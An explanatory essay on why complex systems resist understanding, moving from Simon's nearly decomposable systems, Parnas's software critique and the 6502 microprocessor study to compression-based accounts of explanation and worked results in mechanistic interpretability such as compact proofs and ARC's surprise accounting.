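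Once engineers have checked the adder, they can use it and forget how it works. They build layers of abstraction this way. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and small memories called registers, these form a processor that carries out instructions, and instructions form programs. An engineer working on one layer mostly needs only the specification of the layer below. To read the next 100 bytes of a file, a program sends the kernel the same request whether the file is on a disk or a memory stick. The kernel handles each device with a separate piece of code called a driver. The kernel is so large partly because it supports so much hardware, but a programmer writing a mouse driver doesn't need to know how the printer drivers work.

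People divided the labour of computing before there were computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* cites an example that Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, described in 1832. During the French Revolution, a large group of people calculated mathematical tables, each knowing only their own step, while a leading mathematician could survey the whole process. Nobody surveys every line of Linux. But if a key press does not appear on the screen, a developer can check the program, then the kernel's input code, then the keyboard driver, and stop at the layer where the fault is. The kernel as a whole is opaque to each developer, but most questions about it concern a small part, and the interfaces help developers find that part.

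Relying on specifications works only as far as they cover what matters. In 2018 researchers announced that programs could steal secrets from other programs on most modern processors by measuring how long certain operations took. The processors gave the results their specifications required, but the specifications did not limit what someone could learn from the timing.

### Why some complex systems have short descriptions

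Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) explains in general terms why dividing a system into parts makes it easier to describe. It calls a system nearly decomposable if it consists of groups of parts that interact strongly within each group and only weakly between groups. Each group then behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over longer periods the others affect it only through their total or average behavior.

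Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. After the first few hours, one thermometer in each room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

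Suppose there are 100 rooms with ten cubicles each. A full description of heat flow among the 1,000 cubicles could need a number for each of the 499,500 pairs. A good approximation needs only 9,450 numbers, less than 2 per cent as many. It uses 45 for the pairs of cubicles within each room, or 4,500 in all, and one for each of the 4,950 pairs of rooms. If the rooms are identical, the same 45 numbers describe every room, and the total falls below 5,000.

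Simon says repetition also makes short descriptions possible. Proteins, for instance, are arrangements of only twenty kinds of amino acid. He shortens the description of an eight-by-eight grid of letters from 64 symbols to 35 by naming blocks that recur. Like von Neumann, he allows that a structure without such redundancy is its own simplest description.

Simon acknowledges that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems, but he thinks they are common in nature because they are easier to build. He imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, an unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus has to start the whole watch again, but Hora builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of a call is one in a hundred each time either man adds a part, Simon estimates that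 Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. His approximation underestimates Hora's work by about half, so the exact ratio is about 2,000, which supports his argument just as well.

Simon also considers the less reassuring explanation that we notice mainly the systems we can divide into parts, and that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our understanding. *Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that his account is significantly incomplete for societies because he never took up later ideas about systems whose members keep adapting.

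### Why software is harder than hardware

In the essays published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the software engineer David Parnas explains why size causes more trouble in programs than in other machines. He wrote them when he resigned from a panel advising on computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles.

Parnas begins with machines whose behaviour changes smoothly. A slightly heavier load makes a beam bend slightly more, so engineers can use a few tests and some calculus to rule out surprises between the tested loads. Digital machines do not behave smoothly, but the early ones had so few states that engineers could test every state. Modern computer hardware has far too many states for that, so engineers rely on its repeated small circuits instead, as with the adder. Software has even more states, and it is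 neither smooth nor repetitive. Changing one character in a program can change everything it does, and programmers seldom have a reason to write the same code many times.

Parnas was a leading advocate of modules and agrees that they help, but he objects that people cannot foresee all the conditions that arise when modules interact. If a program has 100 modules and each can be in one of two modes, there are 200 cases to check separately but 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Parnas also wrote that well-structured software was rare in practice, and more recently the scientist Konrad Hinsen has observed that Simon's architecture is still not common in software.

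Simon's argument works best where a weak connection has a weak effect. In his building, little heat passes between rooms, so an error about one room hardly affects predictions for the next. But in software, a single bit that wrongly marks a payment as failed may cause a customer to pay twice. A narrow interface reduces how much a programmer needs to know about another module, but it doesn't limit the damage a fault in that module can do. Simon's account fits a program as long as its modules meet their specifications and the specifications cover the ways they interact. Parnas's warning applies to combinations that nobody considered.

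Parnas's conclusion was more about whether the missile shield's software could be trusted than whether it could be understood. The software would have had its first realistic test in a war too short for repairs, whereas Linux developers can correct faults after each release. The AI pioneer John McCarthy objected in a draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas doubted that anyone could know in advance what the shield would face. Parnas was too pessimistic about proof in the long run. He thought logic was far from handling even small software systems, but people, and lately machines, have since written complete proofs for some real programs.

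### A chip without its manual

Engineers usually have the design of a chip or program to guide them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much of a chip's design the standard methods of neuroscience could recover from the chip alone. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's packaging in acid, photographed the chip under a microscope, and mapped the connections between its 3,510 main transistors. That team then used the map to build a simulator accurate enough to run video games.

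Jonas and Kording knew what a good answer would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts that carry it out, such as registers and an arithmetic unit, and then reads the next instruction. Jonas and Kording recorded the transistors' activity while the simulated chip started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

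"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for only one game, and the rest for two. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, and a game fails if it needs that circuit while starting up. The 186 are therefore not specialised for Donkey Kong or any other game, though a neuroscientist who found cells like them might say they were specialised for a behaviour.

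Other methods gave results that looked like brain data but were just as misleading. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness. Jonas and Kording examined five of these and knew that they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

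Some of the findings were correct. One analysis tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the design, but knowing them does not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

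The map of connections was already a complete description, since the simulator could run from it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse-engineering a system as summarising its computation faithfully and economically, which rules out storing a simulation. Jonas and Kording lacked such a summary. They say they would have done better with experiments that isolated one computation, methods that searched for hierarchies, and above all better theories, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do what.

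### Was it a fair test?

Some neuroscientists objected that a brain is too different from a chip. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, because brains have spare circuits, behave variably and do not separate software from hardware. Anthony Zador was more sympathetic and doubted that current methods would ever show how the brain computes.

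Critics also questioned the choice of experiments. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) points out that breaking a transistor and then testing a game confuses layers of abstraction. The game is a program, so it would be more informative to test whether the damaged chip could still add or compare numbers. Jonas and Kording partly concede this, since they wanted to control the exact code the chip ran. In *Communications of the ACM*, Michael Lewicki adds that one group's failure does not show that a whole field would fail after decades of work with specialised tools.

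NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a more promising procedure. An experimenter would first vary the voltages on a single transistor, then on small groups until the logic gates became clear, then on adders and other modules, and finally use the map of connections to work out how the parts fit together. This would probably work for the 6502, because its designers built it in those layers. The article leaves open whether the brain has similar modules.

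### What trained networks lack

The same doubt applies to trained neural networks, whose engineers choose the layout but don't assign tasks to the parts. Each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, with no documentation of what the numbers mean. Unlike a module in a chip, which usually has one function, a unit in a network may contribute to many. *InterpBench* (2024) describes the prevailing view that networks may represent concepts in superposition, as overlapping patterns over the same units. If so, we can't tell which concept is present from the activation of one unit.

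Simon's parable of the watchmakers gives no strong reason to expect modules in a trained neural network. The watchmaker Hora finishes one stable unit before starting the next, but ordinary training adjusts all the weights together, and a change in one part of the network can alter what is useful in another.

Training produces some structure that nobody specified. In photograph-recognition networks with quite different designs, many first-layer units come to respond to edges at particular angles. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that if networks generally develop similar structures, as some researchers suspect, findings about one could speed up work on others. Searching for circuits currently takes a lot of manual work, and it is harder to know when the search has succeeded than it is with the 6502. Engineers can check a proposed adder against the 6502's design, but a trained network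 has no such record. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a behaviour, and discuss stricter criteria for those who think an explanation must be unique.

### Is the obstacle size or the absence of design?

Size alone cannot be what prevents understanding. The Rubin chip has more than a thousand times as many transistors as the smallest current language models have weights, but engineers understand the chip far better. The 6502 is tiny by comparison, yet standard methods failed to explain it when investigators set aside what was known about its design.

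A small machine that nobody designed makes a better test. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an algorithm modelled on evolution to produce a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. When they removed one element at a time, the network played just as well without neuron 0, so that neuron appeared unimportant. But cutting only neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, even though removing the whole neuron also removes that connection.

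To resolve this, Fakhar and Hilgetag removed elements in many combinations and averaged how much each one added to the score, a measure known as the Shapley value. By this measure, neuron 0, which stands for "no action", was the most important. They found that an input labelled −4 excites neuron 0, while the neuron's connection to itself inhibits it. Removing only the self-connection lets neuron 0 overpower the other choices, and the player freezes. Also removing the connection from input −4 restores the score.

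So even a network of 19 neurons that nobody designed can mislead an investigator, but it is small enough for people to find the mechanism once they know where to look. But this network plays poorly, and its makers evolved it under pressure to stay compact, so it may be easier to explain than an ordinary trained network that plays well.

Researchers can also keep the kind of machine the same and change only whether it has a known design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes tools that compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, so that every step has a known purpose. *InterpBench* trains networks to contain a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations close to those of ordinary networks. The builder of such a network can explain its circuit at once, but someone with only the weights must search for it. This supports the view that a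 record of the design matters more than size, at least for the small programs used so far.

Size matters again when nobody knows how to divide a machine into parts. An engineer has almost nothing new to learn when a chip gains another multiprocessor, but each neuron added to a network doubles the number of combinations of neurons to test. Without known modules, an investigator cannot safely decide which ones to ignore. Even with 19 neurons, Fakhar and Hilgetag tested only a sample of the possible combinations.

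## Why a shorter description need not be an explanation

Whether a description is a good explanation depends on more than its length, because some short descriptions explain nothing and some long ones are very useful. If investigators found the right way to divide a network into parts, their account would probably still be much shorter than the file of weights. Some researchers go further and treat the shortening itself as understanding, which would let them measure progress in bits.

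### The thesis that comprehension is compression

The slogan "comprehension is compression" comes from Gregory Chaitin, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity. He defends it in *On the intelligibility of the universe* (Chaitin 2002), where he takes it to mean explaining many facts with few assumptions. He treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates observations, and the shorter the program, the better the theory. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that a very complex rule is hard to tell from no rule. *Epistemology as Information Theory* retells Leibniz's example. Some equation passes through any finite set of points, so the existence of an equation doesn't show that the points follow a law. If the points are random, the equation will be extremely complex. But if a thousand points all fit y = x², we have found a law and can predict the next point.

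*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a neural network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then quite suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. The network's complexity, measured by minimum description length or a similar quantity, typically falls during this change, as if the network had replaced a large store of examples with a compact rule. This is evidence that compression goes with better performance on new cases, but it doesn't show that a person could read the rule.

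Lillicrap and Kording instead claim that nobody understands a system without a compact description of it. They qualify this with "at least so far" and allow that people or other intelligent beings may find ways to reason about systems that are not compact. Their reason is practical, since someone who knows the short code that trains a network can vary it and use it on new problems. Even if understanding requires a compact description, as they say, having one might not be enough.

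### Short descriptions that explain nothing

The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* discusses a counterexample that it credits to the user jake_mendel. If we compress a network's weights with ZIP, the new file is shorter and contains everything in the old one, but nobody would say that we now understand the network. The new file is also less convenient, because we have to unpack it before running the network.

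One reply to the post suggests that ZIP saves space because the weights roughly follow a bell curve, and the usual number format uses more bits than such numbers need. If so, ZIP would shrink a file of random numbers from the same curve by about as much. Measurements of real models support this, since nearly all of the saving comes from the exponents, which set the rough size of each weight. Knowing that some exponents are more common than others doesn't tell us whether the network translates French or plays chess.

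Another reply gives an example of compression that does help. Suppose a network contains a block of four weights, 0.587785 and −0.809017 in the first row and 0.809017 and 0.587785 in the second, which turns one pair of activations into another. ZIP might halve the space the weights take by finding patterns in their digits, but this wouldn't tell us what the weights do. If we treat the pair of activations as a point on a plane, the block rotates that point by 54 degrees. (The reply mistakenly gives 36.) A whole number of degrees fits in nine bits, and knowing the angle also makes some questions much easier to answer. For example, applying the block 20 times brings every point back to where it started, because 20 × 54 = 1,080 degrees, or three full turns.

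A description can also be too slow to use, like the short program that plays perfect Go by trying every continuation. Chaitin writes that he does not care how long the shortest program takes to run, and that the world's behavior may be hard to work out even if its laws are simple. He quotes Einstein's remark that as the basis of physics becomes simpler, the path of thought from it to experience becomes harder and longer. Running time may be irrelevant to how much information it took to build the universe, but someone who wants to know why a network made a particular decision has to take it into account.

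### Finding one part without unpacking the rest

The post on locally decodable codes proposes that an explanation should also let a reader answer a question about one part of a network by examining only a small portion of the description. ZIP doesn't meet this requirement because it replaces repeated stretches of a file with references to earlier ones, which the reader has to unpack first. Locally decodable codes meet it to an extreme degree, since a reader can recover any single bit of a message from a few bits of its encoded version, even if some of the encoded bits are wrong.

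One such code has an entry for every subset of the message's bits, recording whether the subset contains an odd or even number of 1s. To find the seventh bit, the reader picks a random subset and looks up its entry, then adds the seventh bit to the subset, or removes it if it is already there, and looks up the new entry. If the two entries differ, the seventh bit is 1. A few wrong entries rarely matter, because the reader is unlikely to pick them. But a message of only 20 bits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, so the code is more than 50,000 times as long as the message. According to the post, any code with only two look-ups must grow exponentially with the message's length, and understanding may involve a similar trade-off between shortness and ease of access.

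This seems doubtful, because these codes are long in order to survive errors, and a reader with an undamaged file doesn't need that protection. We could divide the weights into one-megabyte blocks and compress each block separately. A reader could then find a particular weight by unpacking only one block. References could not cross from one block to another, so the file would be slightly longer than an ordinary ZIP file.

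A more serious problem is that quick access to the weights is not much use. The original file already provides it, since anyone can look up the five-billionth weight without reading the others, but that number means nothing by itself. The reader needs to find quickly what some part of the network does, or how the network treats some kind of input. One reply is to question why the parts of an explanation should match the parts of the file at all. Another is to call for "compositional compression", in which the parts have interfaces, like an engineer's modules, so that a reader can reason about one without unpacking the rest.

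### Long descriptions that people can use

An encyclopaedia is a good test of whether understanding requires a short description. It is long, irregular and easy to search, like a telephone directory, but it also contains explanations. Its article on volcanoes, for example, may explain very well why they erupt.

Extra length can even help. A program could work out the encyclopaedia's index from the articles, so the shortest complete description would leave the index out, which would make the book harder to use.

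A long description can still be useful if the reader can quickly find the relevant part and that part is short enough to follow. Lillicrap and Kording write that someone could hear every training image and its label read out and still not meaningfully understand them as a whole. They are probably right, but a bank that wants to know why a network refused one loan does not need to understand all of the data it was trained on.

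The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that Chaitin's notion of an acceptable description is too narrow, since Kolmogorov designed his measure to describe randomness. A casino owner can understand dice very well from the odds, without a theory that reproduces the record of every throw.

### Description length as a tool of interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what procedure a network follows, still rely heavily on description length. They need a way to choose between candidate explanations, and a computer can calculate length without a human judge. But they first have to decide what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations, of the weights that matter on a given input, and of the computation itself.

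The block of four weights shows why the choice matters. If the input is the point (1, 0), the output is about (0.588, 0.809), and a description of the activations gives just those two points. The second weight in each row is multiplied by zero, so a description of the weights that affect this output needs only the other two. A description of the computation is "rotate the point by 54 degrees", and only this description would let a reader predict the output for the point (0, 1).

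A sparse autoencoder is a widely used tool for describing a network's activations. It is an extra network that learns a dictionary of patterns, so that adding up a few of them approximates any list of activations. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. If the dictionary has 131,072 patterns, it takes 17 bits to identify one and perhaps 8 more to give its strength. Describing the activations with 50 patterns then takes 1,250 bits, about a fiftieth of the original. The dictionary itself adds about a gigabyte at 16 bits a number, but the same dictionary serves for every input.

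Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. We could count the things an explanation mentions, count the bits needed to write it down, or measure the shortest program that generates it. If researchers count only the active patterns, they can improve the score by enlarging the dictionary, even until it has a separate pattern for every list of activations they recorded. Only one pattern would then be active at a time, but the dictionary would just be a copy of the data. Counting bits discourages this, because a larger dictionary takes more space and its patterns need longer index numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and stopped patterns from splitting into needless variants.

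Bushnaq and colleagues, who divide the weights themselves into components, describe a similar loophole. For every training example, one could invent a component that only reproduces the network's output on that example. Each training input would then need just one component, but the collection would be a lookup table that does not reflect how the network works and is useless on new inputs. To rule this out, they require the output to stay almost the same when any combination of the components an input does not need is removed. They acknowledge that a short description of the weights that matter is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they lack a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

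### A formula for the length of an explanation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a paper from May 2026, try to make the whole criterion exact. They apply the minimum description length principle to a network's behaviour:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation).

Here L is a length in bits. The first term on the right measures the explanation's complexity. The second is the number of bits needed to correct its errors, so it is zero for a completely faithful explanation. Researchers know exactly what the network computes, so Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation within it, instead of minimising the sum. They also require the explanation to be compositional, meaning that a reader can work out the behaviour of the whole from accounts of the parts and how they connect.

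Since the length of an explanation depends on who reads it, they replace it with an upper limit:

L(explanation) ≤ L(wiring) + L(parts) + L(interpretation).

A computer can calculate the first two terms from a diagram of the network's parts and connections. The last term is the effort needed to translate what the parts do into concepts the reader has. It varies from reader to reader, and Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers have explored it less.

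The worked example is a network that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection as 16. Described as a single block with one input and one output, the network has 4 × 64 = 256 weights and a total length of 2,048 + 48 = 2,096 bits. A diagram with three parts is shorter, at 1,824 bits, but its colour scores still depend on a part that mainly serves the animal scores. Removing that connection, which the network does not need, saves eight more weights, brings the total to 1,744 bits, and lets a reader explain the colours without mentioning the animals.

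However, the shortest description need not show the network's steps. Everything in the example is linear, so we can combine the two steps that lead to the animal scores into one, which replaces 136 weights with 64. The total falls to 1,136 bits and every output stays the same, but the description now omits a step the network carries out. Gauderis and colleagues can prevent this by requiring the explanation to match each part as well as the whole, but this makes the explanation longer.

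By this measure, a shorter diagram improves an explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds in interpretation difficulty. This is guaranteed if the encoding already gives shorter codes to structures that people find easier to interpret. But someone has to know in advance which structures those are, because the formula does not identify them.

They also admit that standard complexity "assumes unbounded computational capacity" and is therefore a poor model of people. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out everything a network does from its weights and would hardly need an explanation. They mention epiplexity as a possible remedy. This measure, from Finzi and colleagues, counts only the structure a reader can extract within a time limit, which would rule out the Go program that tries every continuation. But human readers also have limited memory and know only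 some concepts, which a time limit does not capture.

### What makes an explanation of a network good

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat shortness as one virtue of an explanation among several. They too doubt that a ZIP file helps anyone understand, and they describe explanations as "those compressions that facilitate the understanding of phenomena". This is circular as a definition because it uses understanding to pick out the right compressions, so their other criteria provide most of the account's content.

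They require a mechanistic explanation to concern the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that meet these conditions, they most value those that are simple, fruitful and hard to vary. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts data that its inventors did not have. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves its balance of accuracy and complexity, which they calculate as the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity. Suppose we explain a unit as a dog detector and then add an exception for one photograph that it missed. If the exception takes 30 bits to state and makes the observed data 2¹⁰ times as probable, it adds 10 bits of accuracy but 30 bits of complexity, so we should leave it out.

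They rate four methods against such criteria and find compact proofs especially promising. With this method, researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy, and judge the explanation partly by how much computation it takes to check the proof. The method therefore addresses the problem of running time, but in 2025 nobody knew how to make it work for much larger models.

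Their boldest claim is that trained networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. They use "ur-explanation" to mean the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An extracted explanation should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. For example, we can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time or calculate 100 × 101 / 2, and both give 5,050. If a network's activations contain the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, the formula gives the correct answer but misdescribes how the network reaches it.

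To support this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They argue that networks also predict new data accurately, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. And if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations in every layer, they argue, it is probably close to the ur-explanation, which they believe is unique.

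The argument gives a reason to think that networks pick up real regularities, but not that those regularities form a single account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks may memorise answers or use collections of faulty rules of thumb. *Evaluating Explanations* itself opens with two apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other. Gauderis and colleagues also cite Sutter and others, who found that researchers can match any proposed explanation to any division of a network into parts unless they assume that networks represent concepts in a simple linear way. Without that assumption, a good match would not show that the explanation was right.

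Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a record of a network's calculations trivially explains its output, but they do not consider the record a good explanation. Their claim is therefore useful only if networks also contain explanations that people can understand, a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. In its weaker form, the conjecture is that people can understand most of what is important in the behaviour of such systems. They offer no argument for it, and it would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms.

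They suggest that the length of an understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights, but this alone is a weak requirement. If the number of words grew as the square root of the number of weights, an explanation of a trillion weights would be a million words long and take about 67 hours to read. If it grew as the number of weights to the power 0.9, which still meets the requirement, the explanation would be 63 billion words long and take about 480 years to read.

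### A checklist beyond length

Whether a description works as an explanation for a particular reader depends on at least four things besides its length:

- **Decomposable.** The reader can study one part at a time and then work out what the parts do together. The code that trains a Go network is not decomposable in this way as an account of the finished network, because no line of it corresponds to any particular part of the network's play.
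- **Searchable.** The reader can find what bears on a question without going through everything else. A dictionary of 131,072 patterns needs labels for this, since nobody can look up a pattern known only by its number.
- **Predictive.** The reader can work out, in the time available, what the system will do with a new input or after someone changes one of its parts. We can test this by giving the description to people who have never seen the system run and comparing their predictions with its outputs.
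- **Stated in concepts the reader has or can learn.** "Rotate by 54 degrees" is no help to someone who does not know what an angle is. The right level of detail also depends on the reader's purpose: Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who wants to steer a model may need less precision than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe.

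## How much of a neural network has been explained completely

Researchers have completely or almost completely explained only very small trained neural networks. By one strict standard, the largest network explained has 32 weights. By looser standards, researchers have explained single behaviours in networks with millions of weights, and part of the performance of a language model with 67 million. Each group uses its own test of what counts as explained, and the tests differ most in how they treat the parts of a network that nobody understands yet.

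### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

If we know how a network works, it should take less effort to prove that it works well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each was a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with about 8,300 weights and one attention head. An attention head gives each position in the input a share of attention and adds up information from the positions in proportion to those shares. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

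There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the most direct proof is to run the network on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. The proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

The networks use a simple method in which larger numbers get more attention and the head copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of one multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4, so in the input 10, 12, 15, 20, the 20 gets about 480 times as much attention as the 15. Three 19s together get slightly less attention than one 20.

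Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to shorten the proof. They showed that if such a network is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied inputs made from the same numbers. Checking only the simple inputs took about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, about four million times fewer than checking every input, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent. They call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Sub-cubic proofs, which rely on the whole explanation, took about 2²¹ (2 million) operations, but the best one guaranteed an accuracy of only 70.2 per cent.

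The choice of proof did not change the networks' accuracy. The guarantee fell because the explanation is only approximate, and Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything it left out. For example, suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The score is always 0, but taking the worst case of each term separately gives 0 and −10, for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues used an algebraic trick to avoid some errors of this kind, and without it the guarantee fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

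Such errors get worse when they pass through several stages. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers). In the finished table of scores, the pattern "larger numbers score higher" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so the explanation is nearly exact. But a short proof has to avoid multiplying the matrices out. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

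In a simplified case where a stage adds up 100 small errors with random signs, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 10 times the size of one error. If we don't know the signs, we have to allow for a total 100 times the size of one error. After four such stages, the typical error has grown 10,000-fold and the worst case 100 million-fold. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such "noise" does not build up in a real network. If they are right, a network could follow a simple method even though there is no short proof that it does so accurately.

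The researchers also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The brute-force proof leaves 2³⁰, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to every input. The proofs that use the most understanding leave about 2¹² (4,096), roughly half the number of weights in the network. One sentence can describe the main method, but a large part of each network is still unexplained numbers that have to be checked.

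### Ten weights and 40 bits

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has since concentrated on such estimates. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, intended as test cases for attempts to understand networks fully.

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, meaning an estimate deduced from the weights rather than measured by running the network on examples. If a network chooses between ten answers, "10 per cent" is a very crude mechanistic estimate. For practical purposes, ARC asks whether a mechanistic estimate is at least as accurate as one obtained by testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

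To decide whether it understands a network fully, ARC uses a stricter measure called surprise accounting. Like the minimum description length principle, it adds two quantities, here the surprise in the explanation and any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains once we have the explanation. A result with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a check with two equally likely results adds one bit. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Roughly, if one in a million random settings of the weights were as good as the trained one, training would have supplied about 20 bits of optimisation.

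ARC's simplest worked example is a network that reads two numbers, x₀ then x₁, and outputs the position of the second largest, which is the smaller one when there are only two. It has two hidden units, whose activations carry over from one step to the next. Two weights connect the input to these units, four connect the units to each other and themselves, and four lead to the output. The network is wrong on about one pair in 13,000.

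ARC built a version by hand that is always right and shows the principle. After both steps, one unit holds x₁ − x₀ and the other holds x₀ − x₁, with any negative value replaced by zero. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0, and the network gives the first position. If they are 5 and 3, the units hold 0 and 2, and it gives the second.

The trained network does almost the same thing. Let Δ be its score for the second position minus its score for the first. The units only multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero, so the plane of all pairs (x₀, x₁) divides into six wedges, and within each wedge

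Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four wedges, it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, so a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal there. In the trained network they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

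ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
- Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four wedges costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two wedges costs 11 bits each, or 22 in all.

The total is 40 bits. Deriving the formula for Δ adds no bits, because the derivation does not depend on the particular weights once we know the facts in the first item. The near-equality also gives the error rate. The network changes its answer along a line very close to x₀ = x₁, and it is wrong only for pairs between the two lines. These make up about one pair in 13,000 (2π × 2,048), which agrees closely with the measured rate and leaves almost no further surprise. Estimating the accuracy this precisely by testing random pairs would take tens of thousands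 of them.

ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. But ARC has no independent measurement of that figure, and the weights give only a loose upper limit of 320 bits, if each takes 32. So even for this network, the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

### From 32 weights to 432

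Checking every wedge works for two numbers, but the number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for a network that reads a longer sequence, the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain. ARC's next example is a network with 32 weights that finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of separate checks. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the ten-weight network. It also built an improved version by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

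The next network that ARC studied at length has 432 weights and 16 hidden units. It finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy, and ARC has not managed to understand it fully. ARC worked out roughly what five of the units do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum, if it does. After 2, 5, 3 and 7, they hold about 5 and 2. The other three compare the latest number with the largest so far, but two of them leave one recent number out of that maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used this principle to build a network with 22 hidden units that reaches 99 per cent accuracy.

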